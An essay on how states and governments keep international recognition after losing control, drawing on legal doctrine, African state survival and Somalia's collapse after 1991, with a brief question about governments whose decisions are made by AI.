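# Governments That Keep International Recognition After Losing Control, and What They Suggest About Governments Controlled by AI

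## States, governments and the difference between title and control

In 1991 the interim prime minister of Somalia, Omer Arteh Qalib, was writing official letters from a hotel in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. An uprising had overthrown President Siad Barre that January, rival factions were fighting over Mogadishu, and Qalib's ministers could not work there. Although nobody was governing Somalia, other countries still treated it as a state, and it kept its seat at the United Nations and its property abroad.

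This was legally possible because international lawyers distinguish between a state and its government, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A state, such as Somalia or France, is a lasting legal person that holds territory, treaties, debts and memberships regardless of who governs it. A government is the people and bodies entitled to act for that state at a given time. Recognition is the decision of other states to treat an entity as a state, or a group of people as a state's government. These decisions are separate, so other states can easily recognize a country as a state without recognizing a particular group as its government.

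### The state and the people who act for it

In January 1991 the Republic of Somalia bought a shipload of rice for delivery to Mogadishu. Fighting prevented the ship from unloading, the cargo went to other buyers, and the proceeds, about $2.35 million, went to the High Court in London. Solicitors acting on Qalib's letters asked for $2 million of it, but the Queen's Bench Division refused in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others* (1992). Nobody disputed that the money belonged to the Republic. But Mr Justice Hobhouse found that the Republic "currently has no government", so nobody had the authority to instruct the solicitors, and the money stayed in court.

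That was Somalia's position throughout the 1990s. The Somali state's existence was never in doubt, but no government of it won general acceptance. The British Foreign Office told lawyers in the rice case that it had formal contact with all the factions but did not deal with any of them as a government.

The usual test of what counts as a state comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty that governments of the Americas concluded in Uruguay. Under Article 1 a state should have:

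- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

Only 16 countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by 2016, but lawyers elsewhere use the list too. Hobhouse called the list a classic definition.

Lawyers treat the criteria mainly as conditions for becoming a state, so Somalia could remain a state without a government even though the third criterion requires one. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) quotes the British jurist Ian Brownlie, who holds that once a state exists, civil strife or a breakdown of order does not affect its legal personality. The Montevideo text also tends to support this reading. Under Article 4, the rights of a state do not depend on its power to exercise them, and under Article 6, recognition of a state is "unconditional and irrevocable". Recognition of a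 government has never been permanent in this way, because governments change.

*Recognition of states and governments* (Crawford, 2019) starts from the two standard positions in an old dispute over the legal effect of recognition. On the declaratory view, an entity that meets the criteria for statehood is already a state, and other states merely acknowledge this. On the constitutive view, their recognition makes it a state. Article 3 of the Montevideo treaty takes the declaratory view that a state's political existence is independent of recognition.

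Modern African history fits that article rather badly. The Transkei was one of the "homelands" that apartheid South Africa set up for its black population. Jackson and Rosberg thought it had as much of a working state as some other territories on the continent, but only South Africa recognized it, so it had none of the rights of a state. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, had all of them, because other states had accepted its independence from Britain. A defender of the declaratory view can reply that South Africa created and controlled the Transkei, so it was never independent. That is a fair reply about the Transkei, but it does less to explain why countries with no functioning government at all keep every right they had before.

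### Effective control

No general treaty contains a similar list for governments. In *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, Pavlopoulos (2024) therefore has to look for the criteria in customary law by studying what states have done when they recognized governments or declined to.

The traditional test for a new government is effective control, meaning that it can make and enforce decisions over a territory and its people, with some prospect of lasting. This requires more than holding the presidential palace. In a British case of 1939, Lord Atkin described a government in effective control as one that keeps law and order, maintains courts, and imposes laws that regulate how the inhabitants deal with one another and with the government.

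On this approach, control is the underlying fact, and recognition by other states is evidence of it. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, reasoned this way when he arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over the acts of the Tinoco regime, which had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917. In his award, which the American jurist Philip Jessup quotes in *The Estrada Doctrine* (1931), Taft held that when other states refuse to recognize a regime, their refusal is usually good evidence that it lacks control. He added that the refusal is weaker evidence if they object to how the regime came to power, because they are then no longer judging whether it has control.

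British ministers adopted a version of the same test in 1980. They told Parliament that Britain's dealings with regimes that came to power unconstitutionally would depend on whether the regimes were "able of themselves to exercise effective control" of the territory and seemed likely to continue. The words "of themselves" seem aimed at regimes that survive only with outside support, such as a foreign army.

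The test is harder on newcomers than on incumbents. As the Queen's Bench Division put it in the rice case, insurgents must establish control before they can count as a government, while a constitutional government that loses control may not lose its status immediately. Hobhouse weighed four factors:

- whether the claimant is the constitutional government
- how much administrative control it has of itself, of what kind, and how stable
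- what dealings the British government has with it
- in marginal cases only, how far other states recognize it

Qalib's interim government was not Barre's constitutional successor and administered no territory. Some foreign governments and the UN appeared to accept it, but Hobhouse thought that accepting a regime with virtually no control could only be explained by policy and could not settle the regime's legal status.

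### Why governments stopped announcing recognition

If a government's status depends on control, foreign ministries may not need to declare whether they recognize it. On September 27, 1930, Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that his country would stop making such declarations. Mexico had struggled to obtain recognition from the United States and other powers during its own revolutionary period, and a run of coups in Latin America was now forcing it to judge other governments. Estrada called recognition "an insulting practice" (the English wording given in Encyclopedia.com's *Estrada Doctrine*) because it makes one government the judge of another country's internal affairs.

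Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico would keep its diplomats in a country or withdraw them as it saw fit, without judging, either hastily or after the event, the right of foreign nations to accept, keep or replace their authorities. *Nace Genaro Estrada, creador de la Doctrina Estrada* (2024), by Mexico's human rights commission, CNDH, reproduces part of the Spanish text. An early application came after El Salvador's government changed in December 1931. Curtis (1931), the American envoy there, reported to Washington in the cable *The Minister in El Salvador (Curtis) to the Secretary of State* that the Mexican minister had told him relations between Mexico and El Salvador had continued without interruption, and that the minister had done nothing except acknowledge a note about the change.

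Jessup had some sympathy for the idea. Strong states had come to use recognition as a weapon, and a revolutionary government in the Caribbean had little chance of surviving if Washington withheld it. But he thought the doctrine left unclear whom foreign diplomats should deal with if rebels held the capital and the old government held the ports, and who should receive a payment to the state that fell due during the revolution.

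The same difficulty arose sixty years later in the case over the Somali rice. Before 1980 an English judge would have asked the Foreign Office which government Britain recognized and followed the answer. By 1992 Britain had its own Estrada-style policy. The Foreign Office replied that the question of recognizing the interim government did not arise, so Hobhouse had to decide for himself whether Somalia had a government.

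Britain's reasons for the change were more practical than Mexico's. Ministers complained in 1980 that the public kept mistaking recognition of a brutal regime for approval of it, however often the Foreign Office described recognition as a neutral formality. Most governments have since reached a similar conclusion. CNDH counts more than 150 nations that have adopted the doctrine, though that figure seems high. The International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, reported more cautiously in 2016 that Estrada's reasoning had a place in the practice of most of the states it had studied.

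These governments no longer routinely announce whether they recognize another government, but they still have to decide whose ambassador to receive and whose signature to accept. They still announce the decision when it suits them. In 2019, Britain declared that it recognized Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela, while Nicolás Maduro was running the country.

### Two kinds of statehood

The political scientists Jackson and Rosberg describe the gap between title and control by distinguishing juridical from empirical statehood. Empirical statehood is the capacity to govern a territory and its population, which they define as the ability to pronounce, implement and enforce laws and policies. Juridical statehood is the legal standing that other states confer, whether or not the state has that capacity.

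They drew the distinction because the best-known definition of the state in their field, Max Weber's, rests on a monopoly of force. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim such a monopoly, so by Weber's definition these countries were not states. All four remained states legally, which the two authors attributed mainly to the support of other states.

Robert Jackson later developed a related pair of terms on his own. In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, Jackson (1987) uses negative sovereignty to mean freedom from outside interference, which a state holds as a right, and positive sovereignty to mean the ability to govern and provide for a population. A country can acquire negative sovereignty overnight, at independence, but positive sovereignty takes much longer to build and can decay while the country remains legally independent.

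The term "quasi-state" has two nearly opposite meanings. In Jackson (1991), *Quasi-States*, it means a recognized state that lacks much of what a working state should have. In Kolstø (2006), *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States*, it means a breakaway territory whose leaders control most of the land they claim, have sought recognition without getting it, and have lasted at least two years. Kolstø wanted to call Jackson's cases "failed states" and cited a Google search from May 2005 that gave 120,000 hits for that term and 6,200 for "quasi-states".

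The proposal is reasonable, but "failed" suggests that a state once worked, and many of Jackson's states had little capacity to govern when they became independent. From here on, "quasi-state" has Jackson's meaning, and "unrecognized state" refers to Kolstø's cases.

### Title and control in combination

Somaliland is the leading example of an unrecognized state. It declared independence from Somalia in 1991, after the central government collapsed, and The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026) counts 35 years of self-rule since then. Israel recognized it on December 26, 2025, and the two have exchanged ambassadors, according to *Anticipation Deficit* (Idaan, 2026), an avowedly partisan essay. The United States has not recognized Somaliland, and in November 2026 it reaffirmed that Somalia's sovereignty extends there, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s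 Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

So Somaliland has a little title, and title evidently comes in degrees. Kolstø placed Taiwan, which 28 countries recognized at the time, between a recognized state and an unrecognized one. Control also comes in degrees, so the table below simplifies both.

| | Control | Little or no control |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Kenya around 1980: a recognized state with one of the more effective governments in its region | Somalia in the 1990s: a UN member that nobody governed |
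| **Little or no title** | Somaliland since 1991: self-rule with very little recognition | Katanga after 1963: a secession from the Congo that had collapsed |

From 1960 to 1963, Katanga's leaders held territory that the Congolese government could not enter, much as Somaliland's leaders now hold territory that Somalia's government cannot enter. Katanga's leaders lost control without ever obtaining title. A recognized state that loses control of its territory is in a far better position, because its title gives it time to regain control.

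The examples in the table are states, but the same categories apply to governments. A junta has control without title if it runs a country but foreign governments refuse to receive its ambassadors. A cabinet in exile that still appoints ambassadors has title without control. A state and its government can also fall into different categories at the same time. In 1992 the Somali state still had full title, while the interim government had little recognition and controlled no territory.

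In all of these cases, control means control of a territory and its people. Who controls the government itself is a separate question, which the older tests hardly cover, although the British words "of themselves" come close. Suppose the ministers of a recognized state still hold office, sign treaties and send delegates to the UN, but AI systems in effect make the decisions. Would other states go on recognizing those ministers as its government?

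## Why states without working governments survive

The closest evidence comes from recognized states whose governments had stopped governing much of the country. In 1982, Jackson and Rosberg listed seven African states whose central governments had at some time lost control of important areas: Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). All seven still existed, and their borders had not changed.

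### The argument of 1982

Jackson and Rosberg began with Weber's test of statehood, a monopoly of force. By that test, a rival to the government that establishes a monopoly over part of a country has founded a state. Katanga would therefore have been a state in the early 1960s, and so would Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967 and held out until 1970. Weber's term for places where nobody had lasting control, as at times in Chad and Uganda, would be "statelessness".

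They then compared this with what had happened since independence. No African country had broken up or been absorbed by a neighbor through violence and against its government's wishes. No rebels who had governed large areas had turned them into a new state. Countries could still change their legal form by agreement. The Gambia, for example, agreed to a confederation with Senegal after Senegalese troops helped it put down an armed rebellion in 1981.

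The last step in "Why Africa's Weak States Persist" was to compare African countries with one another. Kenya and the Ivory Coast had comparatively effective governments. In Zaire, by one estimate, the governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 percent of the annual budget. When rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and again in 1978, the army could not stop them, and President Mobutu had to call on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States for help. Yet Zaire had the same legal status as Kenya, and it also survived. Because African states varied enormously in capacity but had the same legal status, the paper concluded that legal status explained their survival better than capacity did.

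This is strong evidence that a state can survive with very little capacity. It is weaker evidence that legal status caused the survival, because every country in the comparison had that status and survived. A better test would look at territories without it. Katanga and Biafra both controlled land and people, but neither survived. The kingdom of Buganda declared itself independent in 1960, but no other state recognized it, and it became a region of Uganda. These cases fit the argument imperfectly, because Biafra also lost a war against a much better equipped army.

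*Sovereignty, territory and authority* (Seymour 2013) draws a rival explanation from the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst: few people may have tried to move Africa's borders. Land was plentiful, population was sparse and governments could not project power far, so conquest offered little. Secession was also rarer than one would expect. The political scientist Pierre Englebert argues that this was partly because local leaders often gained more from a share in a recognized state than from seceding. But Seymour counts about 20 serious secessionist conflicts since independence, and a lack of challengers cannot explain why nearly all of these challengers failed.

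The 1982 argument explains why states survive, but it gives much less reason to expect their governments to survive. Between 1958 and mid-1981, plotters carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of the region. In 1979 Tanzania's army invaded Uganda and overthrew its dictator, Idi Amin, but Uganda kept its borders and its membership of the Organization of African Unity (OAU).

### How other states kept the borders in place

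Legal status could preserve these countries only as long as other states kept granting it. Jackson and Rosberg attributed this continued recognition to African nationalism, the shared insecurity of African governments, international organizations and the restraint of outside powers.

African nationalists had good reason to dislike the borders they inherited. Only about 26 percent of their length follows geographical features, according to Seymour, and the rest consists of astronomical and mathematical lines. In 1958 the All African People's Congress called for the abolition of artificial frontiers. But Africans could win independence only through the existing colonies, and politicians later came to see these territories as the embodiment of their own revolution. Modibo Keita, the president of Mali, said that the colonial system had divided Africa but had also "permitted nations to be born",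 and that African unity now required full respect for the colonial frontiers. In 1964 the OAU, founded by African governments the year before, committed its members to respecting the frontiers they had at independence.

Governments also had a selfish reason to agree. Most of them ruled some group that might want to leave, so a government that backed separatists next door risked having its neighbor do the same. Jackson and Rosberg argued that military weakness made African governments more afraid of subversion and so keener on a common rule against it. They did not think African armies were simply too weak to conquer anything, since weakness had not stopped Tanzania from invading Uganda. When disputes arose, the OAU's chairman or another respected leader would often mediate.

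Seymour points out, however, that African rulers regularly armed one another's rebels. The Ethiopian ruler Mengistu, for example, passed Soviet weapons to insurgents in southern Sudan. But in return, rebels had to play down any separatist aims. The shared fear seems to have done more to prevent border changes than wars.

The United Nations extended the same protection beyond the region. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that colonies should become independent even if they were unprepared, and that attempts to break up an existing country were incompatible with the UN Charter. Countries did not need to be large either. In 1978, 13 African countries had fewer than a million people. After Biafra's defeat, UN Secretary-General U Thant said that the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state, and that he did not believe it ever would. UN membership also discouraged intervention,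 because most other members would condemn anyone who used force in a country without its government's consent.

Outside powers mostly respected these limits. In 1977 Somalia, then a Soviet client, seized the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia with a large Somali population. The Soviet Union switched its support to Ethiopia. The Ethiopian army drove the Somalis out with Soviet and Cuban help, then stopped at the border. Britain and the Soviet Union both helped Nigeria against Biafra. Only Gabon, Haiti, the Ivory Coast, Tanzania and Zambia recognized Biafra. France supplied it with arms but did not recognize it.

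There were exceptions. France intervened in Gabon in 1964 to restore a government that had just fallen, and in the Central African Republic in 1979 to overthrow one, but it preserved the state in both countries. Morocco's occupation of Western Sahara, with tacit American support, is a more serious breach of the colonial borders. It fits the theory in one respect, because Western Sahara had been a Spanish colony and never a generally recognized state, so it lacked the protection Ethiopia had.

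### Independence as a right

*Soberanía y subdesarrollo* (Jackson and Rosberg, 2008), the Spanish translation of a 1986 article, compares African experience with European history. It puts the number of independent political units in Europe at about 200 in 1648 and fewer than 50 in 1900. Stronger states absorbed many of the others. A European government that neglected its army or finances risked losing the country, so survival was fairly good evidence that a state worked. In tropical Africa, by contrast, a government did not need to develop its country to become or stay independent.

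Part of the explanation is that colonial rulers had never needed much of a state either. In the 1930s fewer than 1,400 officials governed 20 million people in Nigeria. Colonial governments did not have to defend their territory against their neighbors, because the European powers had generally kept peace with one another in Africa since the Berlin Conference of 1884–1885. The colonies therefore became independent without many of the institutions that rulers in Europe had built under the threat of war.

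Jackson took the argument further in 1987 by examining these countries' right to independence. In the 19th century, European governments admitted outsiders to their society of states only if they met a "standard of civilization" that Europeans had set, and nearly all of Africa failed it. Anticolonial ideas of self-determination reversed this after the Second World War. A colony now had a right to independence because it was a colony, without first having to show that it could govern itself. Jackson called African states "juridical artifacts" of this accommodating system. The alternative was some form of associate statehood, but he thought full legal statehood was arguably the only way to make these territories independent quickly.

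Two standards of statehood now existed side by side. The older one based a state's independence on its ability to govern, or positive sovereignty, while the newer one required only negative sovereignty. A state that met only the newer standard had the same external rights as any other.

Jackson (1990), in *States and Quasi-States*, the opening chapter of *Quasi-States*, adds that weakness had once exposed a country to conquest but had become a reason to send it aid. States had always differed in capacity, so Jackson thought the important change was in what other states expected of a weak country and what they allowed a strong one to do to it.

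This helps explain why a recognized state can last for years without a working government. If a country had earned its independence by showing it could govern, a collapse would remove the grounds for that independence. Under the newer standard, other states never required a country to show this, so they have no obvious reason to withdraw recognition when its government fails.

### Eritrea, South Sudan and Somaliland

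This arrangement survived the end of the Cold War, which had looked likely to upset it. The superpowers withdrew their patronage, Western donors began to attach political conditions to their aid, and other countries accepted the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Herbst wrote in 1992 that the stability of Africa's state system was "greatly threatened". But when Seymour reviewed the record in 2013, African borders had changed only twice since 1989, in Eritrea and South Sudan, both times with the consent of the states concerned.

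Outside states and organizations helped negotiate a federation between Eritrea and Ethiopia, but they hardly reacted when Ethiopia's emperor abolished it after little more than a decade. Eritrean separatists fought Ethiopia from 1962 to 1991. As late as 1983, the scholar James Mayall thought their chances were hardly better than those of the Somalis who wanted to redraw the region's borders. But insurgents overthrew Ethiopia's government in 1991, the new government agreed to let Eritrea secede, and Eritrea became independent in 1993. Similarly, Sudan's government signed a peace agreement with the southern rebels after decades of war, and South Sudan became independent in 2011.

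Neither case broke the strict form of the rule, because the parent state agreed in both. But they weaken Jackson and Rosberg's stronger claim that international organizations had so far succeeded in outlawing force as a way of making new states in Africa, since it is hard to believe that Ethiopia or Sudan would have consented without those wars. Even after years of fighting, though, the rebels needed that consent to gain legal independence, because other states would not recognize a new state until the parent state agreed.

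Israel's recognition of Somaliland in December 2025 broke the rule, because Somalia had not consented, but it may not change much. Jackson and Rosberg argued that South Africa alone had no right to confer statehood on the Transkei, and the same reasoning applies to recognition by Israel alone. Biafra disappeared even though five states had recognized it.

Somaliland has a better case than either of them. It has governed itself far longer than Biafra did, and no apartheid government created it. It also has its own colonial border. British Somaliland joined the Italian-administered territory to its south at independence in 1960, so Somaliland's supporters can argue that the OAU's frontier rule protects its border. Somalia can answer that the union already existed when the OAU adopted the rule in 1964, so the rule protects the border around both territories.

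Seymour observed in 2013 that outside states had largely left the decision on Somaliland to powerful African states, whose leaders were hostile to secession. Israel has since recognized Somaliland without waiting for them. If several larger states did the same, they would seriously weaken the rule that a breakaway state needs its parent state's consent to be recognized, but the United States still backs Somalia's claim to the territory.

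### Objections to the theory

Some critics doubt that the world divides neatly into states and everything else. Christopher Clapham, a British political scientist, argues in *Degrees of statehood* (1998) that entities meet the criteria for statehood to a greater or lesser degree. Some recognized states do not carry out even the minimal responsibilities of state power, and the people who control them do not behave as rulers normally do. Guerrilla movements, and even voluntary organizations, can take on features usually associated with sovereign states.

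Jackson and Rosberg could accept most of this, since their theory allows the capacity to govern to vary. Taiwan and Somaliland suggest that legal status sometimes varies too, but it varies very little among full UN members. Chad's legal title in 1982 was no weaker than France's, although rival factions had been fighting over the country for years. Jackson and Rosberg's argument depends on comparing recognized states with one another, so intermediate cases like Taiwan and Somaliland do not undermine it.

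In *La soberanía en África* (2011), the Spanish translation of a 2001 chapter, the political theorist Siba Grovogui makes the more basic objection that Jackson measures Africa against an idealized Europe that never existed, where states fit their nations, protect their people and can defend themselves against rivals. Belgium and Switzerland, he argues, were as "artificial" as the Congo, and the great powers designed an international order in which both could play a part out of proportion to their strength. Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and the Vatican survived largely because it suited their neighbors. If so, negative sovereignty is an old European practice. Grovogui argues that the great powers indulged weak states in Europe but subordinated those in Africa, and that Jackson leaves out the economic and political structures through which they did so.

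Jackson and Rosberg have a partial defense. Europe's weak states did not generally enjoy this protection, as the fall from about 200 units to fewer than 50 suggests. They had also noticed a European bias in Brownlie's legal definition of effective government, which assumed that governments rule by legislation, and they widened the definition to cover rule by command and decree. But this defense does not address the criticism about economic structures, and Grovogui's examples make it harder to call the African pattern a revolutionary break with the past. Their explanation of why weak states survive still holds up fairly well. If Monaco exists because its neighbors are content for it to exist, it is another state that survives because others accept it.

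Another worry, which Jackson and Rosberg raised themselves, is that guaranteed survival keeps governments weak. Donors give aid to develop a country, but they cannot make sure that its government uses the money properly without interfering in its internal affairs, which the government has a right to refuse. Incompetent and corrupt rulers can therefore keep receiving resources. Jackson and Rosberg's main example was again Zaire. The lack of outside threats may do further harm. Seymour describes how rulers who did not fear conquest could avoid costly investments in national development and leave large areas almost without administration.

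One reply is that the guarantee cannot explain why some countries did so much worse than others, since Kenya and Zaire both had it and had very different governments. Jackson and Rosberg used the same reasoning to argue that capacity does not explain survival. The guarantee could still have lowered standards everywhere, which comparisons within Africa would not reveal. European states grew stronger without such a guarantee, but they did so through centuries of war in which many of their rivals disappeared, and few people would choose that as a development policy.

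### Whether the protection is weakening

International law protects a weak state's territory and bars other states from interfering in its internal affairs. Seymour found that by 2013 the protection against interference had already weakened, while the protection of territory still held. Donors were pressing African governments to hold elections, share power and give their regions more autonomy. Aid agencies increasingly bypassed central governments and worked with local authorities. But American counterterrorism policy generally strengthened central governments against rebellious regions, and China supported existing rulers and borders.

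The Heritage Institute, a Somali think tank, has since published a gloomier view. In *Somalia’s Juridical Sovereignty and the Perils of an Evolving Post–Rules-Based Order*, Ibrahim Mukhtar argues that legal recognition may no longer be enough to keep Somalia's territory intact. Mukhtar notes that the principle of territorial integrity once worked against Somalia. Its early governments wanted to unite all Somalis in one country, which would have included Djibouti and parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, and the principle helped to stop them. After 1991, the same principle protected Somalia while it was unable to defend itself.

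Mukhtar sees that protection weakening in two recent events, Israel's recognition of Somaliland and an agreement on sea access that Ethiopia signed with Somaliland without Somalia's consent. The argument also concerns conditions inside Somalia, which was united under one government for less than 31 years and has now been divided for 35. About 80 percent of its people were born after the collapse, and some of those in areas held by the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab have known no other government. Mukhtar advises rebuilding institutions and public consent at home, because a state that relies mainly on recognition will be vulnerable if power comes to matter more than law.

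Two events are weak evidence of a general decline, and Somalia has kept its UN seat and its legal claim to Somaliland. But they bear on the reasons Jackson and Rosberg gave for the survival of weak states. Israel, an outside power, did not defer to the recognized government. Ethiopia's agreement is perhaps more worrying for Somalia, because Ethiopia faces separatists of its own and should have as much reason as any African state to respect a neighbor's borders.

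## Somalia after 1991: a state without a government

Somalia's central government disappeared altogether in 1991, and nobody established a widely accepted replacement for the rest of the decade. This was a more complete collapse than in any of the seven countries on Jackson and Rosberg's list, whose central governments had lost control of important areas but still existed. Somalia legally remained a state throughout the decade, but the fallen government lost its legal status as Somalia's government within about a year.

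### How the central government disappeared

General Siad Barre had ruled since a bloodless coup in October 1969. After Ethiopia drove his army out of the Ogaden in 1978, some of his officers tried to overthrow him. Prunier (1995), in *Somalia*, traces the collapse to Barre's response, which was to give the best posts in the army, the civil service and business to members of three clans. Clans that he shut out formed guerrilla movements. One of these, the Somali National Movement (SNM), attacked the main towns of the north in 1988. Barre's forces responded by shelling and bombing the city of Hargeisa, causing thousands of civilian casualties.

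By the end of 1990 the government controlled no more than 10 to 15 percent of the country. Fighters from several movements converged on Mogadishu in January 1991. On January 27, Barre fled the city in a tank, taking the central bank's gold and foreign currency, worth an estimated $27 million.

None of the movements could take his place. Luling (1997), in *Come back Somalia*, explains that Somali clans consist of small groups that unite when they need to and separate when the need has passed. The British Foreign Office similarly wrote in March 1991 that the opposition had lost the one objective its members shared. By then the United Somali Congress (USC), which held the capital, had proclaimed one of its members, Ali Mahdi Mohamed, president. Other movements complained that this broke an agreement of October 1990, but the USC faction in charge of Mogadishu had never signed it.

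The USC then split. General Mohamed Farah Aidid, who had led its fighters against Barre, refused to accept Ali Mahdi, and in November 1991 their factions went to war over the capital, killing or injuring thousands of people. The SNM had meanwhile set up the separate state of Somaliland in the northwest. Another movement held the northeast, and two more shared the south with Barre's remaining followers.

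### The Djibouti agreement

In July 1991, before the worst of the fighting in Mogadishu, the president of Djibouti chaired a conference to form a government for Somalia. Seventeen states took part, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Italy and Saudi Arabia, along with the Arab League, the OAU and the European Economic Community. Six Somali groups sent representatives. The SNM, which ruled the northwest, declined to come, and Aidid, who led one of the two main forces in the capital, seems to have stayed away too.

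The six groups signed an agreement on July 21. They restored the 1960 constitution for up to two years and named Ali Mahdi provisional president for the same period. They also agreed on a 123-member national assembly, regional autonomy, and a prime minister from the northwest. Ali Mahdi appointed Omer Arteh Qalib to that post on August 6, although Qalib had been signing letters from Riyadh as prime minister since May.

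It is hard to say how many states recognized this interim government. Its lawyers told the High Court in London that some states and international bodies had recognized it, but the court's judgment did not name the states. Countries that attended the Djibouti conference did not necessarily recognize the government it produced. The United States sent representatives, but six months later its Agency for International Development reported that Somalia had "no functioning government". The British Foreign Office wrote on August 5, two weeks after the agreement, that the interim government "does not command nationwide acceptance".

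The interim government had almost no control. Even in Mogadishu, Ali Mahdi was only the leader of one militia in a divided city. Little had changed by 1996, when Luling found that Ali Mahdi and Aidid's faction each claimed to head a central government and had each given ministries to their followers. Neither ran the northeast. In the south, a group of clans had set up its own administration in the town of Baidoa, and it lasted until Aidid seized the town in September 1995.

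Everyday life went on without a government, and in some places it went rather well. Luling describes busy markets on the outskirts of Mogadishu and a private satellite service that made it far easier to telephone Somalia than before the war. Somalia still had a population, a territory and an economy, but nobody could sign agreements on its behalf.

### Who spoke for Somalia at the United Nations

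Somalia remained a member of the UN throughout these years, but the evidence from the time does not support the common assumption that a recognized government held its seat.

When Barre fell, Somalia's ambassador to the UN was Fatuma Isaak Bihi, a career diplomat his government had appointed. She supported his claim to office at first but later accepted that his government no longer existed. No other government had given her authority. Even so, in early 1992 Mr Justice Hobhouse, the judge in the London case over the Somali rice, saw some evidence that the UN still treated her as an ambassador for certain purposes.

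Somali diplomats in New York also kept working. The Republic of Kenya (2017) collected draft General Assembly resolutions from October and November 1991 that list Somalia as a sponsor. Their subjects include Israel's nuclear weapons, earthquake and typhoon relief for the Philippines, and the island of Mayotte, which France held and the Comoros claimed. On November 13, four days before heavy fighting broke out in Mogadishu, Somalia co-sponsored a draft on emergency relief for Somalia. The drafts list sponsors only by country, so they do not show who, if anyone, had authorized the diplomats.

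In January 1992 the Security Council passed its first major resolution on the crisis, Resolution 733, which asked the Secretary-General to increase humanitarian aid and seek a ceasefire. It opens by referring to "the request by Somalia" that the Council consider the situation there. The request was apparently a letter that Qalib had signed as prime minister on December 15. Fattoun Mohammed Hassan, a chargé d'affaires (a diplomat who stands in for an ambassador), had forwarded it with a note that Qalib owed his position to the Djibouti conference. The Secretary-General then sent the resolution to Ali Mahdi, addressing him as interim president.

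The Council had therefore treated a letter from a claimant who governed nothing as a request from the state. This wording let it act at a member's invitation without deciding who governed that member. Hobhouse inferred little from this. He called the evidence of the UN's position "not wholly satisfactory" and thought Hassan's note suggested something less than full recognition. He added that neither membership of an international organization nor a vote on credentials, the documents that entitle delegates to speak for a state, amounts to recognition of a government.

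In later years UN officials dealt with Somali factions without treating them as a government. *Legality in a Collapsed State* (1996) quotes a Security Council mission that met faction leaders in October 1994 and described "a vacuum of civil authority and governmental structure". The General Assembly's new president, Theo-Ben Gurirab of Namibia, told members at the opening of their September 1999 session that warlords had "destroyed Somalia", according to the United Nations' *1st plenary meeting* (1999).

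The best case that Somalia was continuously represented comes from Kenya. In a boundary dispute with Somalia, the Republic of Kenya (2018) argued that Somalia had taken an active part in diplomacy throughout the 1990s, sponsoring resolutions and concluding agreements, until a Transitional National Government was established in 2000. Kenya had an interest in arguing this, because it wanted to show that Somalia could have objected to Kenya's maritime claims. Even if Kenya was right, it showed only that Somali diplomats were active, not that they were acting for a government.

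So the common claim conflates the state's membership with having a recognized government. Somalia remained a member throughout, although it had no recognized government for most of the period. This evidence does not show whether anyone presented formal credentials for Somalia each year, or exactly when the Transitional National Government took over the seat.

### The rice money in London

To decide what to do with the proceeds of the rice, a London judge had to determine who could act for Somalia. Ambassador Bihi held the original bills of lading, which a buyer needed to claim the cargo. The court ordered her to hand them in so that the rice could be sold, and the net proceeds, $2,353,991.95, were paid into court under an order of March 13, 1991.

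In January 1992 the interim government's solicitors, Crossman Block, asked for $2 million of the fund, which had grown with interest to about $2.5 million. The remainder was enough to cover any claims by the shipowners and other commercial parties. At a hearing of about 20 minutes, Mr Justice Saville ordered the payment unless someone came forward with a good reason against it.

Bihi came forward, deeply hostile to Ali Mahdi, but did not ask for the money herself. She argued that Somalia had no government, so the court should keep the money until the country had one. Hobhouse, who took over the case, refused to make her a party because she had no standing in Britain to represent the Republic. But he accepted her suggestion that the court needed a neutral lawyer to assist it, and Stephen Richards, the lawyer the Attorney-General appointed, agreed with her about the money.

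The interim government's solicitor made the serious argument that a state can go to court only through its executive, and that no other Somali institution could receive the money, which the country urgently needed to fight a famine. Hobhouse disputed the solicitors' authority but not the country's need for the money.

The Foreign Office had by then written to the parties' lawyers three times. In March 1991, according to Hobhouse's summary, it described the situation as "fluid and confused", and in August it said it was "very difficult to judge" who the government of Somalia was. In February 1992 it ruled out dealing with any faction as a government, and on March 9, four days before the judgment, it confirmed that no single body was administering the country.

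Richards asked the court to give these letters particular weight, and Hobhouse agreed only in part. He thought that if the Foreign Office had been dealing with the interim government as a government, that evidence would have been almost impossible to rebut. A lack of dealings proves less, since Britain might refuse to deal with a regime over its human rights record even if the regime is firmly in control. He treated what the letters said about events inside Somalia as ordinary evidence, and perhaps not the best evidence.

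Hobhouse also rejected a theory he found in the work of some academic lawyers, including James Crawford. They held that courts should still follow the British government's view of who governs a country, and infer it from the government's behavior now that ministers no longer announced it. Hobhouse thought this impractical. Ministers had said in 1980 that their attitude could be "inferred" from their dealings, but he read this as information meant for the public and other governments, not as a test for judges.

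Hobhouse then applied his own four factors. The interim government failed on the first three, which were constitutional status, control of territory and dealings with the British government. The fourth, recognition by other states, counted only in marginal cases, and this was not one. On March 13, 1992, exactly a year after the order that had put the proceeds into court, he directed that none of the money should go to Crossman Block without a further order.

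Keeping the money in court meant that the Republic could not spend any of its more than $2 million on food during a famine. But Crossman Block's client was one side in a civil war, and the judge could not ensure that the money would reach the hungry. Holding it at least preserved it for whoever might one day be able to act for the whole country.

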